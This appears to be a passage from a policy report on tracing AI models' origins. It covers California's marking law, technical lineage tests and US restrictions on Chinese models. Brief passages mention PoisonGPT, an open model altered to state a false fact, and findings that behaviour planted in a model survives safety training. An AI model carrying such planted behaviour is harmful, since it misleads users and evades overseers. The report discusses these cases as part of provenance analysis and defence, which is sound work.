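SB 1000 requires the mark only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the effect on open weights depends heavily on how that phrase is read. The law requires the mark to be hard to remove from the picture, but it doesn't require the marking step to be hard to remove from the software. A developer whose model adds a durable mark by default has therefore arguably complied, and the law deals separately with people who later alter the system. The text doesn't fit well with the argument that the duty disappears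 because no mark is feasible when the user controls the system, or with the argument that a developer who can't guarantee the mark may not publish in California at all.

### Licences that nobody can revoke

Those separate rules caused most of the argument over the bill. An earlier draft would have required developers to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had altered the system so that it no longer complied. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, which lets people safely build on each other's work. They preferred the EU's approach to marking, under which developers need only notify downstream users of good practice.

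Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that GitHub had misdescribed free-software licences and that the AI systems in question aren't free software. He has a point about the licences, since some of them end when a user breaks their terms. But a developer can't end a standard licence because a user broke a California law that the licence never mentions. Many model licences restrict use, but some image models carry standard open-source licences, so the problem is real.

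Under the final law, a developer that learns an identifiable licensee has altered the system in this way must either end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't do so, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General. Developers have no duty to monitor licensees.

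An open-source developer can therefore keep its licence intact and send a letter. This is a workable compromise for companies that build public products on open models, because the developer can identify them. It does little about someone who anonymously downloads a model, deletes the marking step and makes fake pictures, because the developer doesn't know who that person is. If the altered system stays on a home computer, its owner isn't offering it to the public, so the developer's marking duty probably doesn't apply to them either.

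*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that legal duties should follow what each party knows and controls. California took this approach when it revised its age-check law for operating systems to exempt people who distribute them under open licences. SB 1000 follows this principle only partly. It requires developers to act only on what they know about licensees, but it puts the marking duty on everyone who publishes a system, including people who will never see any of the pictures it makes.

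Websites that host weights may be affected most. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't place the required marks. The state enacted that duty in 2025, when the act covered only systems with more than a million users. SB 1000 kept the duty but removed the threshold, so a site like Hugging Face now has to consider image, video and audio models from every publisher. The word "knowingly" gives it some protection, because a site that hosts millions of models can't test them all. But once someone complains about a model, the site will find it safer to remove it than to argue about technical feasibility.

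Congress may extend marking nationwide. The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, which Senators Schatz, Curtis and Warner introduced on 24 June, would require providers of generative AI systems to disclose that what those systems generate is AI-generated content. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. Its drafters will face the same problem with open weights that California has unless they place the duty on whoever runs the model for the public, since that person controls the marking step.

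## Technical tests of a model's origin

A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model can leave the lineage field of its bill of materials blank or falsify it. A regulator's ability to catch this depends on the evidence available. An exact copy can be identified in minutes, and a regulator with access to both models' weights can usually determine whether they share an origin. Answers from a hosted service are weaker evidence, and distillation may leave no clear trace.

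### Hashes and signatures

The easiest check is to compare the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of two models' files. Matching hashes show that one file is an exact copy of the other. A hash doesn't show who published a file, though, and someone who replaces the file on a download page can often replace the hash listed beside it.

Digital signatures fill that gap. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as working with models of any format or size. Developers sign the hash of a model's files with their own keys or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. To check a signature, a user enters the identity they expect to have signed the model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild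 West of ML*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting it.

Google (2023) argued that signing models would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered an open model to state a false fact and uploaded it under a name close to the original developer's. The altered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. This works only if users check that the signer is the developer they expect, since an impostor can validly sign a model under its own name.

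A developer's signature, like a chip's signed report, doesn't show how the model was made. Google acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model and recommended adding a signed description of how the developer built it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, proposes building towards tamper-proof records of a model's development. Such records would help a prosecutor because a company could not secretly change its account later, but the original account could still be false.

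Any fine-tuning changes a model's hash, so a regulator trying to recognise an altered copy has to measure how similar the two models are.

### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two models that different companies trained from scratch have almost nothing in common. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A simple test therefore treats each model's weights as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated.

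*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to judge whether two models are too similar for coincidence. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between two models that started from separate random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, whose order in the file depends on the random starting weights. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely. With only ten units, all ten would line up by chance once in 10! ≈ 3.6 million cases, and real models have far more units.

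Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture (210 pairs) and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for the related pairs they list with Llama 2 were below about 10^-307, too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

The result holds after a great deal of further training. One of the 21 models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 percent of the original amount. That exceeds the one-third threshold at which the European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider. So a company could be legally responsible for a model as its provider even though the model's origin can clearly be traced from its weights.

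False alarms don't seem to be a serious problem either. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not link the models at any of four checkpoints, though the last checkpoint came after only 18 billion tokens, which is early in a modern training run.

The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, and deliberately disguising a model can defeat it. A second version, which matches units by how they respond to text, works across architectures and still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to build a smaller model. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be.

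Other methods compare the models' internal activity while they process the same text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 56 models from seven families. The table gives the results when a similarity of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
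| PCS | Weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Which words the model attends to | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | How activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

Three of the methods matched most of the unrelated pairs. These errors come partly from the similarity formula the methods use, which gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 with only 200 samples. Correcting the formula lowered that score to 0.001, but unrelated language models still averaged 0.69, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

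The cutoff of 0.5 makes some of these methods look worse than they are. AttnDiff's scores averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated pairs, so a higher cutoff would have removed many of its errors. No cutoff would cleanly separate REEF's scores for related and unrelated pairs. Even with the corrected formula, REEF scored one Qwen model as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own instruction-tuned version.

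Tang and colleagues designed TrFP, the only method with a perfect score. It made no mistakes on 672 unrelated pairs, but its true false alarm rate could still be about 0.4 percent, or higher because the pairs come from only seven families. TrFP also addresses a weakness of direct comparison. When developers cut Llama 2 down to a much smaller model, the cosine similarity of the weights fell almost to zero, but TrFP still detected the relationship.

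All these tests need access to the suspect model's internals, which a company with a closed model may refuse to give. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fingerprint based on the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing harmful requests. A company would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its model's fingerprint matches without revealing the weights. The fingerprint survives fine-tuning, quantization and merging with other models, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. This is a serious gap because models without safeguards are often the ones a regulator most wants to trace. The regulator would also need evidence, perhaps from hardware attestation, that the company had tested the model it actually serves.

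A match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Release dates often settle this, but not when a contractor supplies a private model and claims to have built it on an approved one. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes comparing how well each model predicts the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting that data, so the model that predicts it noticeably better is probably the descendant.

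### Comparing answers from a hosted service

If a company offers only hosted access to its model, the regulator can send the model questions and compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. Even unrelated models will sometimes agree, because nearly every model continues "To be or not to" with "be". *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) therefore uses random prompts with no obvious continuation and compares only the next token. It also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, similar models that are clearly not its parents. The suspect counts as derived only if it agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control.

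For example, suppose the suspect agrees with Kimi K2 on 50 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the gap is nearly eight standard errors and chance can't plausibly explain it. A one-point gap could easily arise by chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters. At 3,000 prompts, precision (the share of positive results that were correct) was 90 to 95 percent, and recall (the share of derived models that the test found) was 80 to 90 percent. Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. With 30,000 prompts, a one-point gap would be about 2.5 standard errors and could count as significant, but such a small resemblance may only mean that two developers used similar data.

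The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 percent on a set of general-purpose models and below 10 percent on a more varied set. Two medical models will resemble each other more than either resembles a general chatbot, even if different developers built them. A regulator would therefore have to justify its choice of controls as carefully as its choice of questions.

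A later paper, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), tested the method from Nikolić and colleagues on 770 pairs drawn from 56 published models and found that its performance depends heavily on how the models are prompted. Many chat models expect each question inside a template that marks it as coming from a user. With those templates in place and the false alarm rate held at 1 percent, the method found only 19.4 percent of related pairs. When every model received plain text instead, it ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly better than Stemma's own method did. But a hosted service usually adds its own template, which an outsider can't remove.

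Stemma uses multiple-choice questions to look for shared mistakes that suggest two models are related. It selects 40 questions on which the parent model confidently and consistently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10. Across the 770 pairs, Stemma found 87.8 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false alarm rate. It found 93.5 percent in another trial that varied the instructions and settings around the models.

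The 1 percent rate is based on only about seven false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. Neither team tested its method against a company that knows about the test and tries to defeat it. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason to try, so recall would probably be lower in real investigations than in these experiments.

### Why distillation is harder to show

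Since distillation doesn't require the original model's weights, the new model can have its own random initialization and a different architecture and size. Zhu and colleagues therefore count it as independent, so a negative result from their test isn't evidence for or against distillation.

That leaves the model's behaviour as evidence, but one model can resemble another for innocent reasons. The web contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote, so a developer may train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a question. Two developers may also buy the same data from a contractor. To prove distillation, an investigator has to show a resemblance that shared data doesn't explain.

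Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, try to detect whether a suspect model was distilled from a teacher model by comparing it with small "shadow" models. They train some shadow models on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then measure how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning and see which group the suspect resembles. The test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, meaning that it should wrongly flag about 2 percent of models that were not distilled.

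That result is promising, but the case was very easy, with one teacher, small suspects and an auditor who knew what innocent training would look like. Costs could rise quickly for larger models. An auditor who simply ranks the suspect against innocent shadow models needs at least 49 of them to reach a p-value of 0.02. Training 49 models like Kimi K2 from scratch, at roughly $4 million each in chip rental, would cost nearly $200 million. If the suspected distillation happened during a small fine-tuning job, and the auditor had the model from just before it, repeating that job 49 times at $26,000 each would cost about $1.3 million.

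Another approach tests whether the student was trained on the teacher's answers. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than to text it has never seen, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses this difference to test for training on another model's output. A company like Anthropic could, in principle, run such a test with the answers it had sent to suspicious accounts. However, *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found existing methods for recognising training data ineffective on distilled reasoning. It proposes a better measure but reports that the measure is weaker on data from the original training run.

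Testing whether one model was distilled from another is easier when the suspected student's weights are public. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which suits a complaint by an American developer of a closed model about an open Chinese one. If both models are closed, the investigator may have to train stand-ins for them, as *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) does, and any difference between a stand-in and the real model makes the result less certain.

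Regulators who check the EU's training summaries can therefore expose a false statement about copied weights much more easily than one about distillation. Account records, payment records and employee testimony may be more persuasive evidence of distillation than a statistical test.

### What a training record would add

A developer that keeps an exact, ordered record of its training data can run a much stronger test on a hosted model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on language models' tendency to memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The test measures how much probability the suspected model assigns to a sample of the original developer's training examples, and checks whether later examples score higher.

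The effect is tiny for any one example but adds up over many thousands. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, there is no reason for an unrelated model's behavior to match that order, even if it learned from the same text. This removes the main source of false alarms in tests that compare answers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the method on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases the p-value was at most 10^-8. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict text. In one OLMo model, the traces were still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although the test then needed 256 million tokens of queries. The method also revealed an apparent error in one model's documentation, which named a cleaned-up dataset when the developers had almost certainly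 used the original version.

The test works only if the original developer supplies the record. An American agency looking for descendants of Kimi K2 would need Moonshot's cooperation, whereas comparing weights requires only the published file. The developer should also sign a hash of the record before any dispute begins, because otherwise it could invent an order afterwards to fit a rival's model.

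Training records can also help a company under suspicion show that it trained a model from scratch. Comparing the model with known ones can't prove this, because the company might have started from one that nobody else has seen. The company could keep its data, settings and regular snapshots of the weights, including the random initial ones. An inspector could then rerun short stretches of the training and check that each snapshot leads to the next. The inspector would need to allow some tolerance, because small rounding differences between chips build up and make an exact match unlikely.

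Storage would be a minor expense for Kimi K2. Its 15.5 trillion training tokens take up 62 terabytes at 4 bytes each, and 100 snapshots of its trillion weights take up about 200 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing both would cost about $5,200 a month. Rerunning 1 percent of the training would take 21,000 chip-hours, which would cost $42,000 at $2 an hour.

Disclosure is the more serious drawback. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers may not want to reveal their data because of copyright claims and competition. They suggest releasing only part of the record, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. That would be enough to test whether another model was derived from it, but an inspector who wants to rerun the training would need the full record. Developers would probably have to give that to a trusted examiner who keeps it secret.

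### From a positive result to a penalty

When few models derive from a restricted model, even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 1 percent are derived, using a test with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate. The test correctly flags 90 of the 100 derived models and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15 percent, are derived from the restricted model.

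In general, if p is the share of tested models that are derived, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, the share of positive results that are right is

rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

The table shows how this changes with the test and with the models the regulator chooses to examine. The second row uses the figures for Stemma.

| Derived models among those tested | Recall | False alarm rate | Positive results that are right |
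|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 87.8% | 1% | 47% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |

Lowering the false alarm rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. Even with perfect recall, only 17 percent of the models flagged by the test in the first row would be derived models. The regulator can also improve precision by starting with models that are more likely to be derived, such as large models from companies that show no sign of having had enough chips to train them. The 90 to 95 percent precision that Nikolić and colleagues reported doesn't apply to general screening, because derived models made up most of their test sets.

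False alarms also become more likely when a regulator compares one model with many possible parents. At a 1 percent false alarm rate per comparison, a model unrelated to any of 50 candidates has about a 39 percent chance of matching at least one, if the errors are independent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that one earlier method wrongly flagged most unrelated models when there were 50 candidates. The paper's own method evaluates all the candidates together and picks out those unusually close to the model being tested. In trials on a collection of 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters, where two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both 96 percent of the time and named 2.1 models on average.

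Qiu and colleagues also offer a "non-infringement score" that a company could use in its defence. It averaged above 0.85 for models with no parent among the candidates and close to zero for derived ones. But the score is a p-value, so a high one means only that the test found no significant link. The score could also be high because the test used too few questions or because the true parent was not among the candidates.

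A regulator therefore shouldn't fine a company or ban its model because of a hosted test alone. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for enforcement. A positive result could reasonably justify a request for training records, followed by a confidential comparison of weights. In the example, a reliable weight test would clear nearly all of the 495 non-derived models and confirm most of the 90 derived ones. Repeating the hosted test with new questions would help much less, because two models that learned from similar data may resemble each other on those questions too.

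Companies might refuse to hand over their weights, so the law would need to penalise refusal and require secure handling of any weights it obtains. The regulator would also have to prove more than that one model was derived from another, because fine-tuning a published model is often legal. The offence may be a false statement about the fine-tuning, a breach of the published model's licence, or a sale to an agency that bans that model. If an employee entered the wrong base model on a form by mistake, a correction would usually be enough.

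## US measures against models developed in China

The United States has no general rule against an American company fine-tuning a Chinese model, running it on American servers and selling it under its own name. The company's customers may never learn where the model came from. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives proposed much broader restrictions, under which a model's origin would determine whether federal contractors, and in some cases power and water companies, may use it.

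### The comparison with Huawei

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

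The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than radios on cell towers, because a company can download a model once and pass it on "adapted, renamed" inside other products. They also have evidence that Chinese models are spreading. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report attributes 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading open-model website to Chinese models. In a ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Download counts are a rough measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a single download can serve a company for years.

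### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The committees examined three companies as examples of a wider pattern and did not treat them as lawbreakers. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb later told Reuters that its AI activity runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

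DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models, as *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) points out.

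DoorDash's answers also weaken the comparison with Huawei. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. A phone company also depends on Huawei for repairs and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer no longer exists.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model. This is the committees' strongest example in support of a provenance rule. Airbnb knew it was using Qwen, but a bank whose programmers used Composer 2 would have had no reason to think it was using a Chinese model.

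### What the committees want

The report makes 12 recommendations, some of them under the heading "Know What Is Running". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The standard would establish what counts as a model's origin and what evidence a supplier needs, and the bill of materials would pass that information to the buyer.

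The committees would also bar models developed in China from federal systems and contract work, though agencies could get waivers in limited cases. In critical infrastructure, the bar would apply only to high-risk functions. These proposals are not yet binding.

A bar limited to "contract work" would be milder than the 2018 law on Huawei equipment. Under that law, federal agencies generally may not contract with a company that uses the equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract. Under the narrower bar, DoorDash could sell meal deliveries to an agency while using Qwen elsewhere in its business, but a software contractor could not use a coding tool built on a Chinese model for the agency's project.

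Limiting the infrastructure ban to high-risk functions is also sensible. A water company that lets a model adjust its pumps takes a much larger risk than one that uses the same model to sort complaints.

### The DeepSeek order

DHS has already imposed a narrower bar, in an order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must either remove their products immediately or request an exception. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law already restricted DeepSeek on those of the intelligence agencies.

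Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on the date of the order, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. In that case, a supplier that learned of the order from the published notice would have been too late to ask its agency to request an exception.

Most of the risks that DHS cites concern DeepSeek's own app and website, which send users' data to servers in China. These risks don't arise when an agency runs the weights on its own machines. The only argument DHS gives that could justify removing a locally run copy is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

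The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that these will be hard to track. The phrase clearly covers a chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights. It could also cover a payroll program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code, even though the finished program contains no model.

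Such orders can bind contractors as well as agencies. National Law Review explains that federal contracts offered since December 2023 must include clauses that keep excluded products out of the supply chain. The government announced its first exclusion order under this system only in September 2025, against the software company Acronis. The clauses require a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry", which means searching the information it already has and does not require an audit. This search could miss a DeepSeek model that a supplier has renamed.

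Two bills in Congress overlap with the DHS order on DeepSeek. One of them, Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, would ban all models from foreign adversaries from federal systems. It had not passed as of October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The bill would cover models from Alibaba and Moonshot, which the DHS order does not. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

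The Senate bill S. 765 is narrower and doesn't seem to have become law either. It covers the DeepSeek application and successor applications or services from DeepSeek's owner, High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. An agency could argue that DeepSeek weights running on its own server are neither the application nor a successor to it, so the bill doesn't cover them.

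### Which derivatives count as Chinese

A ban on models developed by Chinese companies would probably not cover Composer 2. A ban on anything developed using a Chinese model would cover it, but would also cover models with a much weaker connection to China. The table applies both rules to some real models.

| Model | Connection to China | Ban on models developed by Chinese companies | Ban on products developed using Chinese models |
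|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba trained it | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama further on its own model's answers | Covered | Covered |
| Composer 2 | Anysphere started from Moonshot's weights | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines used some training examples that Kimi K2.5 wrote | Not covered | Possibly covered |

Inkling is the hardest case. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, did Inkling's main training independently and used Kimi's answers only to start the fine-tuning.

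If the government is worried about hidden behaviour, it has good reason to treat Composer 2 and Inkling differently. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that behaviour deliberately planted in a model can survive later safety training, so a derivative of Chinese weights could inherit any behaviour planted in them. Training on another model's answers seems less risky. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up another's traits from apparently unrelated text, but this generally failed when the two had different base models. A model can still learn whatever the answers openly contain, such as a slanted account of Taiwan, but a developer can find and filter out such answers.

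A rule based on descent also needs a stopping point. If every descendant counts as Chinese, a small company could lose a federal contract because someone else fine-tuned a Chinese model three versions earlier. A compute test like the European Union's would let a derivative stop counting as Chinese after enough further training, but nobody has shown that any particular amount of training removes a planted behaviour. For high-risk uses, a strict descent rule with waivers for models that pass independent tests seems better. For low-risk uses, such as summarising an agency's meetings, naming the base model should be enough.

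### The plan to make companies disclose

The Trump administration is considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Three people told Reuters about the plan, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

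Reuters describes the disclosure plan as a "name and shame" campaign that would discourage the use of Chinese AI without banning it. One advantage over a ban is that a company with a good reason to use Qwen can explain why and keep using the model. Moolenaar welcomed the plan and said that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

Neither the Treasury nor OSTP has an obvious general power to dictate what companies put on their websites, so the administration might need a new law or the help of a regulator, such as the SEC, which oversees disclosures by listed companies. Companies might also object on free speech grounds to a notice designed to embarrass them.

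A disclosure rule would need to define "use". If a test download counts, DoorDash would have to list models that never reached a customer. If only models in consumer products count, the rule would miss a bank that uses a Chinese model to screen loan applications. The rule would also need to specify whether retrained models count, since Thomson Reuters, for example, uses a Qwen model that it says it has "substantially retrained".

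A company can't disclose a base model that its suppliers haven't told it about. Before the independent developer's discovery, a Cursor customer could have honestly posted a notice that didn't mention Moonshot. The duty to disclose should therefore start with the company that builds the derivative model, because it knows which base model it used. Without penalties for suppliers that conceal a base model, requiring public notices would mostly embarrass companies that keep good records.

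### Distillation and the origin of a capability

American officials also question whether the Chinese developers built their models honestly. In April 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" whose developers had exploited American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. In his view, a model's provenance includes the source of both its abilities and its weights.

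In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It says they did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction.

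The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to how the companies got access. Developers sent requests through cloud companies and resellers that hid who was asking, used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic limits, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. They collected the models' written reasoning and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked them.

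The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but the number of tokens alone doesn't establish this. Five billion tokens would be only 0.03 percent of Kimi K2's training data. However, a few billion well-chosen tokens can have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach its reasoning methods to smaller Llama and Qwen models, which would be 4 billion tokens assuming 5,000 tokens per example. So the advisory's figures are consistent with a large gain in reasoning ability, though the developers still had to do the original training.

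Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't obviously make a published model unlawful to use. Moonshot would have broken terms of use that bind account holders, but downloading Kimi doesn't make an American a party to Moonshot's agreement. The American laboratories are also unlikely to succeed with a copyright claim, because American law requires a human author and a model's answers usually have none. They may have good claims against Moonshot, but would find it much harder to bring one against a hospital that downloaded its weights.

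Inkling shows how complicated this kind of provenance can be. Sequoia notes that a Western laboratory is allowed to learn from an open Chinese model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same use of their models' answers. If the advisory is right, some of what Thinking Machines learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude or GPT. An accurate record for Inkling would name Kimi K2.5, but it would include the American models behind Kimi only if Moonshot admitted using them. Sequoia's account suggests a different remedy, in which American laboratories would let American open-model developers train directly on answers from the laboratories' models.

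Rep. Bill Huizenga's bill H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, aims to punish companies that copy American AI models (PYMNTS, *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*). A draft would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly copy these models through queries, and then to consider placing them on the Entity List or imposing sanctions (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, April 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to take up the bill that month, and there is no sign that it has become law.

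The word "consider" leaves the decision to the President, who could identify Moonshot and then do nothing. Distillation is also hard to prove with technical tests, so the government would have to rely on account and payment records. American laboratories hold many of these records, and they compete with the companies they would be accusing.

### What the Entity List does to an open-weight developer

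After Moonshot released new weights on 27 July, the administration reportedly considered adding the company to the Entity List, according to Lawfare. It was also considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Reuters reported on 20 November that officials had not yet taken such action.

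Listing Moonshot would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it any item subject to the EAR that its entry covers, which usually means all such items. Someone who downloads Kimi receives a file and sends Moonshot nothing that the EAR controls, so listing would not stop an American from downloading the model, fine-tuning it or publishing the result.

BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The listing may have slowed the company by making American chips and tools harder to get, but Zhipu has continued to publish weights and people have continued to download them. The House committees report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

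After the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, Google stopped supplying its private apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open-source part of Android because the Export Administration Regulations don't cover published software.

Listing would affect private cooperation. If Moonshot were listed, for example, an American company that fine-tuned Kimi for chip design would need a licence to send Moonshot the unpublished weights for advice. It would also need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished technical notes on fixing a fault in the model, though posting the same notes publicly would generally avoid the requirement.

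### How sanctions would differ

Just Security published a proposal for escalating penalties against companies that distil American models. It would combine the Entity List with sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and two lists of companies linked to China's military. The effects on a developer would differ greatly from one measure to another.

| Measure | What it mainly restricts | Effect on downloading published weights |
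|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending the developer items subject to the EAR | None |
| Blocking sanctions | Almost all dealings with the developer, including payments | Disputed |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Americans buying the developer's publicly traded securities | None |
| Section 1260H list | Defense Department purchases from the developer | None |

If Moonshot were under blocking sanctions, an American could not pay it, sign a contract with it or buy its hosted service. A free download is harder to classify, because Moonshot receives no money but grants the downloader a copyright licence. The Treasury could argue that granting the licence is a service from a blocked company.

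The downloader would have a good argument that the weights fall under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act's exemption for informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The exemption fits an existing public file better than it fit Legion's claim to a hosted service. The Treasury could still argue that weights are functional software, which nobody reads for information.

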